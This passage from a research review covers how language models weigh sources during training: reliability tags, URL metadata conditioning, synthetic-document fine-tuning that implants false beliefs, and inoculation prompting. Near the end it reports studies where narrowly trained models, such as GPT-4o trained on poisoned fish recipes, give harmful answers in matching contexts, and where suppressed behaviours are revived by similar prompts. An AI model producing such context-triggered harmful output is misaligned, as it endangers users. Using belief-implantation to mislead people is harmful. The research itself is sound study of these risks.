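The order "alias, person, tag" most resembles a forum post that ends with "I hold shares in this company". With this order, the tag had no effect on the name question and only a weak effect on the others. That agrees with Li and colleagues' finding about newspaper names at the end of a biography. The weak effect is interesting because a tag at the end can't change how the model predicts the words before it. One possible explanation is that the model also learns to predict the tag, which adjusts the same weights that process the alias and the person.

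Larger models showed more of the effect, which first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. This may be partly because they have learned more facts, since a model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived cannot detect that a definition is wrong. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B, in the larger models of the GPT-Neo family, and with questions about some 6,900 films, books and other works. The paper lists T5-3B, a model with a different architecture, as another replication, but the detailed results are unclear. In one version of that test, accuracy fell during training, and in another, neither stage showed an effect.

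Two further variations are relevant to pretraining, which differs from this set-up. When the researchers merged the two stages into a single run, the effect was just as strong, so a model doesn't need to finish learning about its sources before it is trained on new claims from them. Larger batches, in which the model processes more documents before each update to its weights, weakened the effect. With batches of 16,000 documents, close to the whole dataset, it practically disappeared. But the model's accuracy also fell overall, so it is hard to know how much of the weakening was specific to the tags.

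### Without pretraining, and without text

Pythia had already been trained on a large corpus, where it might have learned a general habit of checking sources. To test whether the effect depends on such a habit, the researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial task. Each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and each question asked whether that number appeared in a list of eight numbers. Some definitions gave the right number and some the wrong one, again with two tags. Over 50 runs, the effect was weak but statistically very clear.

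When the researchers included more questions about each alias in this toy task, the model could reach 99% accuracy on new questions, but the definitions stopped making any difference. The model could evidently work out each number from the questions alone. Training may put little pressure on a model to learn which sources are reliable if it can learn the facts without them. That pressure would be greatest where direct evidence is scarce but not absent, because with none the model couldn't learn which sources to discount.

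The researchers also reproduced the effect in an image network. The "aliases" were grids of handwritten digits, and the definitions paired each grid with a grid of letters. A pattern of black and white squares along the top served as the tag. For each question, the network had to give the letter that matched a highlighted digit. Once there were at least 50 grids to learn from, it did much better on new grids with the reliable pattern. The researchers used new images of the digits at every step, so the network almost never saw the same picture twice. In that respect, its training was closer to pretraining than Pythia's 20 passes through the stage 1 data.

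### Why a tag would change what a model learns

Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss three explanations, none of which they consider complete.

The first is gradient alignment. A gradient records how the error on a text would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights, and training uses it to decide how to adjust them. Write g_d for the gradient of a definition and g_q for the gradient of a related question. After one small step of plain gradient descent on the definition, with step size η, the error on the question changes by approximately

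−η (g_d · g_q) = −η |g_d| |g_q| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, cos θ is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer to the question. If they are at right angles, cos θ is zero, and the model can memorise the definition without getting any better at the question.

The hypothesis is that after stage 1, the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag align well with the gradients of questions about the same person. The researchers tested this by computing gradients for the stage 2 definitions and questions before the model had trained on any of them. The average cosine was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. Their gradients were also larger, which further increases the change in the formula. This result bears on the earlier question of whether a model that discounts a claim changes its weights less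 or stores the claim with "according to the tout" attached. In this experiment, definitions with the unreliable tag produced smaller and less useful updates from the start.

That measurement doesn't really explain the effect. If training on a definition improves the answers to a question, then to a first approximation the gradients of the definition and the question must be aligned, so the measurement partly restates the result. It leaves open why stage 1 produces the alignment. Earlier theoretical work found that training on small random batches favours weights for which different batches produce similar gradients, and that this tendency weakens as batches grow. The batch-size experiment fits this theory but can't confirm it, because accuracy fell generally with large batches. Another measure of alignment, the squared distance between gradients, showed no effect or a slight one in the wrong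 direction, which the researchers attribute to the larger gradients of the reliable definitions.

The second explanation is selective retrieval. Perhaps the model stores both kinds of definition, in slightly different places, and learns in stage 1 to retrieve only the reliable kind when answering questions. It would then store new definitions in the same places as old ones with the same tag, and continue to ignore the unreliable ones. If so, the model would learn as much from the tout as from the analyst but use the tout's claims less.

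To test this, the researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations while it processed a question about an alias. One probe was trained to detect whether the alias had a definition in the training data, and the other to identify that definition's tag. Both probes did no better than chance when the definitions used the standard order of tag, alias, person, but they succeeded when the order was alias, tag, person.

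The reversal curse may explain the difference. The model learns to predict the tag from the alias only if the alias comes first, so only then can a question about the alias lead it to recall the tag. But the effect also appeared in the standard order, where the tag comes first. Krasheninnikov's summary of the paper (2024) therefore calls the retrieval hypothesis wrong or incomplete as stated, since the model probably does not suppress unreliable definitions when it answers.

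A modified version could still be true. The model might retrieve only from the place where reliable definitions are stored, and get random noise if nothing is there. But then the activations should differ between aliases with a reliable definition and those without one, and a probe should detect this difference. A linear probe can also miss information that a more complex classifier would find. Still, the result shows that a model can discount a source during training even if no record of who made the claim can be detected when it answers. Web pages often put their source first, in an address or a byline, so a model might learn less from some sites' claims without retaining which site made them.

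By contrast, models can retain a trace of when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six similar datasets in sequence and found that its activations encoded the order. In the published version, probes separated early from late material with about 90% accuracy. After further fine-tuning, the model could itself name the training stage about 80% of the time. The experiment did not involve unreliable sources, but a model that keeps track of timing might use it to handle conflicting claims, for example by favouring the more recent one. An experimenter comparing the tout with the analyst would then also need to hold timing constant.

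The third explanation is that the tags acquire meanings. After stage 1, the reliable tag might mean something like "is" and the unreliable one "is not". Stage 2 would then teach the model that bgn is Darwin and that qwe is not Curie, so it would make sense for only the first statement to lead to Darwin-like answers. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) gives a related account, in which the model infers a source's reliability as a hypothesis that explains the training data.

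This account is the most intuitive, but it doesn't explain why the weights would change by a different amount. Knowing what a tag means lets a model interpret a definition while reading it, but the model is trained only to predict the next token. The researchers also tested the idea directly by training only on stage 2, with "is" and "is not" in place of the tags. The model internalised the "is" statements better when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as the country where the person lived, whereas the learned tags did affect answers about attributes. So the model's prior understanding of "is not" had less effect than a random string that had appeared with unreliable definitions. This suggests that a model needs more than a sign of unreliability it can understand, and that the sign may also need to have predicted errors in other documents.

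### Choosing between two named outlets

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran a related experiment with more natural-looking sources and a much larger model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unsourced descriptions, each of which matched one of the two outlets. If TechNews is 75% reliable, it matches the unsourced descriptions for three-quarters of these 40 chatbots, and BusinessNews matches them for the rest.

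Berglund and colleagues then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had only the two conflicting reports. The table gives the average and standard deviation over five training runs.

| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that match TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% (± 2) |
| 90% | 10% | 100% (± 0) |
| 75% | 25% | 92% (± 6) |
| 50% | 50% | 60% (± 7) |

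When TechNews was 75% reliable, a model that copied the frequencies in its data would have followed it about 75% of the time. The actual model followed it 92% of the time, which is close to always picking the more reliable outlet. When the outlets were equally reliable, the model followed TechNews 60% of the time, which might be chance or a slight preference for a name that sounds more knowledgeable about chatbots.

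These effects are much larger than those Krasheninnikov and colleagues found, but the task was easier because the model only had to recall a description, not use it. Another experiment in the same paper shows that using a description is harder. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 behaved as described in at most 6% of tests, hardly more than the 2% without any training. Training on 300 paraphrases instead raised this to 17%. Berglund and colleagues made some early attempts to combine source reliability with acting on the descriptions, but the results were inconclusive.

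The outlet experiment also doesn't show that the model learned less from BusinessNews. It might have stored both reports equally well and learned that a description with no outlet attached usually agrees with TechNews. Under the mixture formula, the model gives TechNews's answer to an unsourced question because the question resembles the unsourced descriptions in training, which in turn resemble TechNews. The model might still have answered perfectly if asked what BusinessNews had reported. The two-stage experiment is less open to this objection, because each new alias had only one definition and the model had no rival report to select. Its failed probes are also evidence against selection when the model answers.

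### From unreliable tags to interested authors

These experiments show that next-token training can make a model learn less from a source with a bad record, without any instruction to do so. Whether ordinary pretraining also makes models learn less from promoters and sellers depends on several factors that the experiments leave out.

A source in these experiments is a fixed string, and the model sees a great deal of evidence about it. In stage 1, each tag appeared on 1,000 definitions, and each definition could be checked against five answered questions. A stock tout may post only a few dozen times under one username, mostly about shares that no other document in the corpus discusses. To discount him, the model would have to recognise features he shares with other touts, such as breathless urgency or a disclosed holding, and apply what it learned from them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have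 something like this in mind when they compare their tags to Wikipedia and the forum 4chan. They also found that the effect persists when the tag is followed by "According to many texts", which makes the definition slightly more natural. But the tag was still a fixed string, and they list the use of toy datasets as a limitation and leave the kind of data that real models train on to future work.

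Reliability here also means agreement with other training documents. By that standard, the 60 shops that repeat the same battery-life figure would count as very reliable, so training would teach the model to learn more from them. The researchers warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could likewise make the sources that repeat them look reliable.

The largest gap is that these experiments don't test the effect of motive. As in the earlier toy worlds, no source gains from being believed, and the unreliable tag is wrong about everyone. A model that learned to discount the tout's username in this way would also wrongly discount his private diary. Nor would this training teach a model that relies on an honest analyst to stop when she buys shares in the company she is writing about.

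The same method could test for this with one change. Each definition could carry two strings, one identifying the author and one indicating whether the author gains if readers believe it. In stage 1, every author's definitions would be false when the author stands to gain and true otherwise. In stage 2, the experimenter would introduce new authors, some with a stake and some without. If the model internalised definitions more strongly when the author had no stake, it would have learned to discount interested authors as a class. That would still be a learned association between a string and errors. To show that the model allows for incentives, the experimenter would have to replace the string with a description of the author's situation, such as owning the shares being discussed, so that the model has to infer who gains.

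## Web addresses and other source labels in pretraining

Web addresses are a counterpart to the random tags in the fine-tuning experiments. Developers normally discard the addresses before pretraining, so the model trains on the tout's post without the address of the forum it came from. In metadata conditioning, developers pretrain on documents joined to a label such as a web address, topic or quality score. Some models learn faster this way, but that doesn't mean they become more selective about whose claims they absorb.

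### How the labels enter training

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, describe a simple recipe called MeCo:

1. The developer puts the site's domain name above each document, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org", then a blank line and the text.
2. The model reads the label, but training ignores how well it predicts the label. If M is the label and x₁, x₂ and so on are the document's tokens, the loss is −Σ log p(xₜ | M, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over the document's tokens only.
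3. For the last 10% of training, the developer removes the labels so that the model learns to work without them.

The last step matters a great deal. A model that saw labels throughout training averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests when the prompts had no label, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. Masking the loss on the labels matters less, since training on them made later performance only slightly worse in preliminary experiments.

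In the mixture formula, a label removes the need to infer who is writing. If a shop's address appears above a page about the cordless drill, the probability of "excellent" is 0.95 however the page opens. Training on that page could then change the model's predictions for the shop while leaving its predictions for testers' sites mostly unchanged.

Researchers first used such labels to control a model's output. In 2019, Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL on documents that began with "control codes", such as the name of a website or a Reddit forum, so that users could choose a style by starting the prompt with a code. Korbak and colleagues (2023) labeled passages of pretraining text as good or bad, using scores from a model of human preferences. They report that this reduced undesirable output, even under adversarial prompts, while the model kept its other abilities. Khalifa and colleagues (2024)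 added document identifiers in a short training stage after pretraining so that the model could cite the document behind an answer, which gives the model a representation of its sources. Korbak's method is closer to discounting, because the model trains on the bad text and learns to distinguish it from the good text. However, the researchers supplied the labels, which marked whether text was acceptable, not whether it was true.

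### Storing facts among junk

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied how source labels affect the knowledge a model stores. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored. After seeing each fact 100 times in varied wording, a model could hold about one bit per parameter.

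They then mixed this useful text with junk, so that only an eighth of the training tokens came from the original biographies. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, so many that each appeared rarely, if at all. In some runs, the researchers put a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" above every Wikipedia paragraph.

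| The other seven-eighths of the text | Tag on useful text? | Times each useful fact appeared | Useful knowledge stored, compared with no junk and 100 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely repeated biographies | No | 100 | About 1/20 |
| Rarely repeated biographies | No | 300 | About 1/3 |
| Rarely repeated biographies | No | 1,000 | About 3/4 |
| Rarely repeated biographies | Yes | 100 | About 1/2 |
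| Rarely repeated biographies | Yes | 300 | About the same |
| Biographies of the same 1,000 people | No | 100 | About the same |

A model with 100 million parameters would thus store roughly 100 million bits of useful knowledge without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk if the useful text was tagged. The training data contained no explanation of the tag. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can identify knowledge-rich domains on their own and learn more from them. The tag plausibly lets the model store useful facts in weights that training on the junk rarely changes, but the experiment did not test this.

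Both kinds of biography were equally true in their invented world, and the useful ones differed only in that their facts came up again. By that standard, an honest analyst's only report on an obscure mining company is junk, while a battery-life figure that 60 shops repeat is useful knowledge. The junk didn't contradict the useful text and nobody gained from it, so the result doesn't show a model learning to trust a good source. The last row of the table supports this reading, because highly repetitive text did no harm to the useful facts, and learning to discount it would not have helped the model.

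### Faster learning from real web pages

Gao and colleagues applied MeCo to real web text. Their model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests. An ordinary model trained on the same data scored one percentage point lower, and one trained on 240 billion tokens scored the same. They also found gains in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and on three web corpora, although each result comes from a single training run.

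Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tested several kinds of label on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They labeled a random 90% of the text throughout training, which removes the need for a final phase without labels. With full web addresses as labels, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Without examples, the final scores were nearly equal, at 46.9% and 46.7%.

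Two other results from Fan and colleagues are reasons for caution about the method. Adding a quality score to the address left the model slightly worse than an ordinary one. When they followed the MeCo recipe, including its final label-free phase, they found no gain. They suggest that differences in data, models or testing software could explain this.

In their first study, quality scores and topic categories did not help. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests that those labels were too coarse. The quality labels had only three levels, because the corpus already excluded documents with low scores for educational value. When the researchers used a two-digit score instead, the model performed as well after 60 billion tokens as the baseline did after 100 billion, the same result as with web addresses.

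| Label before the text | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, freely worded | 47.3% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| The same five new tokens on every document | 47.1% |

Among the parts of the address, the domain name alone gave 47.2%, the rest of the path 46.9%, and "https://" 46.6%, although most of the model's attention went to "https://". The path often summarises the page, so a model can copy words from it. This makes the text easier to predict without teaching the model anything about the author, which could be why addresses reduced training error more than the other labels did.

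### What faster learning shows about trust

A label might speed up learning by helping the model keep different kinds of text apart. It might instead save storage for facts worth keeping, as in the junk experiment. Or it might lead the model to give more weight to some sources' claims, which is the only one of these effects that would amount to trust.

Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, so that Wikipedia's pages still shared a label but the label no longer contained the word "wikipedia". The model did just as well, at 56.7%, so it didn't need to recognise a site's name or know its reputation. It may still have learned a reputation for each string, since random tags acquired something like one in the two-stage experiments.

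Labels can also help without identifying the source. Short topics written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%. A promoter's page and an independent journalist's page could share that topic, so a model can gain nearly the full benefit without distinguishing them. The five identical tokens in *Beyond URLs* contain no information about any document, yet they produced about 40% of the gain from full addresses. The model seems to have used them to store information it had inferred about each document, because it attended to them differently in high-quality and low-quality documents. It may have learned to recognise quality unaided, but this does not show that it learned to discount low-quality documents.

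The tests also provide little evidence about trust. Most of the questions are about science or everyday reasoning, where few authors gain from spreading a wrong answer. The exception among Gao and colleagues' tests is TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. MeCo raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but training an ordinary model on 80 billion more tokens raised it to 37.8%, as did selecting the training text for quality. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning more in general, and a three-point difference between single runs could be partly due to chance.

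None of these studies gave a model matching claims from a reliable and an unreliable site and then asked about them without a label. The test with the two mining licences could fill this gap if the developer labelled every page by site and other pages usually bore out the analyst's claims but not the tout's. After a final phase without labels, two questions would separate the explanations:

| Main effect of the label | Neutral question about each licence | "What did the tout's site report?" |
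|---|---|---|
| Keeps kinds of text apart | Treats both alike, unless the question resembles one site's text | Usually right |
| Saves storage | Knows of the analyst's licence more often | Often wrong |
| Changes the weight of claims | Accepts the analyst's licence more readily | Usually right |

In the final phase, the last tenth of training, any post by the tout has no address above it. The model could then apply what it learned about his site only if it recognised him from the text.

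### When a label replaces recognition

Training with labels may make that recognition worse. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied this with an artificial language. Five levels of rules generated each string of symbols, and each level had two versions, giving 32 possible grammars. Half the strings had a label stating which version applied at none, one, three or all five levels. The researchers then gave the trained models the beginning of an unlabelled string and counted how often they completed it grammatically.

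| Levels given in the label | Prompt of 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

The models that had seen the more detailed labels failed almost completely on very short prompts. Probes suggest that these models were slower to identify the grammar. After five symbols, their activations predicted it no better than chance, while those of the model trained without labels already did somewhat better. By 50 or 100 symbols, the difference had largely disappeared. Average prediction error on unlabelled text was practically the same for all the models, so it did not reveal any of this.

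Higuchi and colleagues explain the result by splitting prediction into two tasks: inferring the missing label from the text, and predicting the text that goes with each label. Training with labels makes it easier to learn which text goes with each label but gives the model less practice at inferring labels. A model trained on posts that were always labelled as coming from the tout's forum might not recognise him in a single unlabelled sentence, though it probably would in a long newsletter. A neutral question is also short, so it gives the model little evidence about which kind of source should answer.

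Source labels look more helpful in real text. *Beyond URLs* trained probes to identify which of 13 journalists had written a *Guardian* article, using up to the first 100 tokens. Accuracy was lowest after ordinary pretraining and highest after training with full web addresses or detailed topics. This is compatible with the artificial-language results, where labels harmed recognition only when prompts were very short. However, longer prompts only removed the harm in the artificial language, while labels improved recognition of the journalists.

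A developer can also train recognition directly by putting the label after the text and leaving its loss unmasked, so the model has to predict the label from the text. In the same study, a model trained to predict detailed topics this way matched the baseline with 20% fewer tokens. Predicting addresses helped less, with a final score of 46.8%. A model trained this way on the tout's posts would get better at naming his forum, but the task would not reward it for doubting what he wrote there.

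### Putting an address in the prompt

Once a model has trained with web addresses, a user can place one above a question. Gao and colleagues compared a model's scores when given the address of Factmonster, a trivia site, with its scores when given that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The table also includes the same model's scores with five worked examples instead of an address.

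| Test | No address | 4chan | Factmonster | Five examples, no address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 69.6% | 66.7% | 70.7% | 75.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 43.2% | 41.1% | 45.7% | 44.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 54.7% | 53.6% | 60.9% | 63.8% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 48.4% | 47.8% | 52.4% | 51.2% |

Every score rose with the reputable address and fell with the disreputable one. On CommonsenseQA, the gap between the two was 7.3 points. The model evidently had information that it did not use by default, which counts against the idea that a model answers neutral questions from its most reliable sources.

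But Factmonster differs from 4chan in format as well as accuracy. It consists largely of quiz-like facts, so its address also suggests that a short, correct answer should follow. Worked examples provide the same hint without naming any source, and on the last three tests they changed the scores by a similar amount. Putting invented addresses such as "factquizmaster.com" above the questions also raised the MeCo model's ten-test average, from 56.7% to 57.2%, although the model could not have learned during training whether such sites were reliable. A fairer test of trust would compare an accurate site with an inaccurate one that has the same format and subjects.

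An address also affects what a model writes when it isn't answering a question. When prompted with "en.wikipedia.org", the MeCo model produced text several times less toxic than an ordinary model did without an address. The address also reduced the ordinary model's toxicity, but by less, presumably because ordinary pages contain some web addresses too.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi tried to strengthen the effect by exaggerating the difference that a label makes. A model gives each possible next token a score before converting the scores into probabilities. If s₀ is a token's score without the label and s₁ its score with it, the exaggerated score is

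s₀ + γ(s₁ − s₀),

where γ = 1 simply applies the label and larger values go further. With γ = 1.5 and the address of Britannica, GPT-4o's average rating of the model's continuations on history rose from 5.7 to 6.7 out of 10. These ratings are hard to interpret, however. When the researchers gave an ordinary model the label "Quality Score: 5", which it had never seen in training, the same procedure raised its rating from 5.5 to 7.0.

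With γ = 4 and the label of a personal fashion blog, the model wrote that Julius Caesar's assassins killed him because he wore too much jewellery. This error is harmless, since nobody would consult a fashion blog about Caesar. The failure was subtler with a reputable label, the address of a medical news site. The model continued "Paris is known for" with 150 years of medical excellence and credited the city with the discovery of insulin, which took place in Toronto. The address made the text more medical but no more accurate. A promoter could get the same result by writing in the style of a medical journal.

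### Labels in production, and labels that text cannot change

At least one developer has used source labels at full scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes how StepFun trained a 196-billion-parameter model on examples that each began with labels for content type (such as code, book or web page), language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion of more than 17 trillion tokens, the model also learned to predict these labels. StepFun then kept the labels but masked their loss, assuming the model had learned to use them. The report doesn't compare this model with one trained without labels, so it shows that the method is practical at this scale but not how much it helped. StepFun's own web crawler also screens out pages written mainly to attract search traffic, so if the finished model gave promotional claims little weight, that filter would be as likely a cause as the labels.

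All of these methods put the label in the same stream of tokens as the text, and they share a weakness that Castillo and colleagues point out in ordinary models. If a model infers its source from the text, whoever writes the text controls the inference. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can make the model predict more Reddit text. In the same way, a promoter who writes like an analyst could get his words treated as an analyst's.

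Their experimental model, Mancelle-3B, receives its labels through a separate network. The part of the model that predicts text can read the labels, but the text cannot alter them. During pretraining, the researchers also spliced together passages from different documents. This made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next, so the model had to rely more on the labels. The finished model was more resistant to adversarial prompts than comparable open models. However, its 844 labels describe the next passage's topic, not who wrote it. When nobody supplies labels, the model predicts them from the text so far, which gives the text back some of its influence.

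A similar channel could record each document's source. This would stop the tout from passing as an analyst just by writing like one, but the tout could still pay to place an article on the analyst's site.

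## Documents that carry their own signs of credibility

When a document has no label, a model's only evidence of its credibility is the text itself, such as an institution's name, technical vocabulary or a warning at the top. Researchers can test whether such signs affect learning by generating documents and changing one sign at a time. Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this in the appendices of *Believe It or Not*, the study in which models absorbed plausible falsehoods despite warning notices.

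### Implanting a claim and measuring belief

Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on many generated documents that assert a chosen claim. One of their claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers describe, over several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences.
2. A language model thinks up types of document (such as news articles and textbooks), then ideas for each type, then writes the documents and revises them.
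3. The researchers put the same short tag above every document and mix 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They train a model to predict the text, as in pretraining, but leave the tag out of the loss.

The main model was Llama 3.3 70B after post-training, so the results show how a finished assistant, rather than a base model, absorbs new documents. The 24 false claims ranged from egregious ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, to plausible ones about recent events.

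A model may repeat a claim when asked but not rely on it. Tian and Rizoiu (*Misinformation Without Triggers*, 2026) trained eight models on false documents about capital cities. When asked directly, the models chose the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. But in a card game that depended on the same facts, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true documents.

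Slocum and colleagues therefore measured the depth of belief in three ways:

- Use in related tasks. The model writes code for a smart oven, say, or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Resistance to challenge. The researchers tell the model that its recent training included something false, ask it to find errors in a text that makes the claim, or have another model argue against it for four turns.
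- Internal resemblance to known truths. They train a probe on ordinary true and false statements and check whether it classifies the implanted claim as true.

Most of the plausible claims did well on all three. The egregious ones held up less well. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers searched for any direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They found one that exposed most of the falsehoods, but it missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

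### Names, vocabulary and agreement

To test credibility, the researchers had Claude rewrite the finished documents in four ways, changing as little else as possible.

| Change to the documents | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| Well-known, credible people and institutions | No clear difference |
| Believable but fictional people and institutions | No clear difference |
| No affiliations or other marks of credibility | No clear difference |
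| Lay language in place of technical language | Lower on some tests |

The drop with lay language was largest on a test in which the model reads detailed accounts of the true and false worlds and judges which is more likely. Those accounts are highly technical, so a model trained on plain wording might do worse simply because the wording is unfamiliar. The rewriting also made many documents more generic. For both reasons, it is hard to tell whether the model trusted lay language less.

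The result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that their model favored formal styles when biographies conflicted. Even without a conflict, the model learned facts faster and more accurately from newspaper and scientific styles than from casual ones. Style may therefore have a modest effect whether or not other documents contradict a claim. An institution's name might matter less because anyone, including a promoter, can cite a famous university.

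Consistency and directness had a much larger effect. The researchers started with poor documents that contradicted one another, stated the claim vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise the documents, focusing on one kind of fault at a time. Belief rose substantially when the documents became more consistent or stated the claim more directly, but making them more realistic helped much less. Variety also mattered. When the researchers generated the same total of 40,000 documents from more kinds of prompt, the model's answers to direct questions changed little, but it used the claim much more in related tasks.

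This counts against the idea that models discount organised persuasion. A disciplined astroturfing campaign makes one claim directly, consistently and in many different forms, and those same features led models to adopt implanted claims.

The model's prior beliefs offered some protection against false claims. The probability it gave to the false answer before training predicted how strongly it would come to believe the claim, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most measures (1 would be perfect prediction). But this discounts implausible claims regardless of who makes them, so it would do little against a promoter who invents a believable drilling licence.

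The rewritten documents varied the standing of the people and institutions in them, which is closer to competence than to motive. None gave an author a financial reason to make the claim. The implanted claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, would have suited a test of motive. It exaggerated the drug's trial results and support from regulators, and the researchers could have attributed the same documents to the drug's manufacturer in one run and to independent neurologists in another.

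### Warnings and instructions to pretend

The researchers also tried several ways of telling the model that the text was false. In some of these tests, they replaced the documents with generated conversations between a user and an assistant.

| Text added to the training example | Format | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Short notice that the text is synthetic and meant to implant a falsehood | Document | Lower only for egregious claims |
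| Notice that it is a fake document from "Makebelievistan" | Document | Lower only for egregious claims |
| Longer notice that summarises the account and identifies the false parts | Document | Lower only for egregious claims |
| Notice at the start of the user's message | Chat | Lower only for egregious claims |
| Notice at the start of the assistant's reply | Chat | Lower only for egregious claims, by slightly less |
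| False account, with an instruction to pretend it is true | Document | No belief in egregious claims; other claims weaker on the comparison test |
| False account, with an instruction to pretend it is true | Chat, as a system prompt | No belief in any category of claim |

(A system prompt is a standing instruction to an assistant, placed before the conversation.)

When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily identified the disclaimers and said the content was false. The experiments don't show whether training failed to use this ability or the models recognised the warnings during training and learned the claims anyway.

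The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document fine-tuning before implanting the claims. It believed the claims just as much as a model without that training. By analogy, a model could read thousands of articles about stock touts and still learn just as much from what the touts write.

Absorbing a claim can make its source seem more credible to a model. After training, models rated documents on their implanted subject as more realistic than the original model did and, for some plausible claims, as more realistic than ordinary web pages. A finished model may therefore consider a source credible partly because it has already absorbed that source's claims.

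### Why pretending worked

The instruction to pretend and the warnings both indicated that the account was false, so that information cannot explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction put the model into a role, and that training changed how it played that role rather than what it says as itself. On this view, the model learned from the chats, but what it learned stayed tied to their context. After the researchers removed the system prompt, the model answered normally.

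A technique called inoculation prompting uses the same idea to control behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would pick up both habits. When the training examples began with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English when the prompt was removed, though often still in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Adding the prompt to only the Spanish half produced a model that answered in French.

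Tan and colleagues think this works because the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising. If p is the probability a model already gives to the next token, a training step pushes up that token's score in proportion to

1 − p.

Suppose the model normally gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01, so the push is 0.99. If the prompt raises the probability to 0.9, the push falls to 0.1, and training does little to make the model use more Spanish in general.

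Other evidence fits this account. A prompt worked only if it described the unwanted behaviour, and a similar prompt that didn't had no such effect. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the more strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training, the more it changed what the model learned. In one case, a prompt brought out more of a trait than the training answers contained, and training then reduced the trait.

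But surprise may not fully explain the effect of the instruction to pretend. The longest warning also summarised the false account, which should have made the rest of the document easier to predict, yet models still absorbed the plausible claims. The instruction was less effective in documents than in chats. Post-training teaches an assistant to obey system prompts but not the opening lines of a web page, so obedience may also matter. Comparing the model's prediction error under each condition would help separate the two explanations.

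Base models have no system prompts during pretraining, but a document's opening can still make the rest less surprising. After a headline like "Hot stock tip!!!", a good model predicts praise and urgency, so the promoter's enthusiasm might teach it little that carries over to other contexts. But the headline does not help the model predict that a particular company has won a drilling licence. If models learn less from text that surprises them less, learning to imitate promoters would do far more to keep a model from absorbing their tone than from absorbing their specific claims.

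A name can also provide the context. Tan and colleagues first trained a small model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" before these answers limited the spread of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. So a model that has learned what to expect from a named speaker may generalise less from that speaker's habits.

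### How well the context holds

Even when training ties a behaviour to a context, similar contexts can bring it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that prompts worded like the inoculation prompt could trigger the unwanted behaviour, even if they had the opposite meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same problem with an invented token meant to quarantine bad behaviour. The behaviour often returned when the researchers negated the prompt or replaced the token with an English synonym. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that best revive a behaviour produce activations similar to those from training, although this evidence is only correlational.

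A model can also tie a behaviour to the subject of a document without any added prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which only the fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained poison. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. A model could similarly confine what it learns from stock touts to conversations about shares, but that is where the touts' claims do the most harm.

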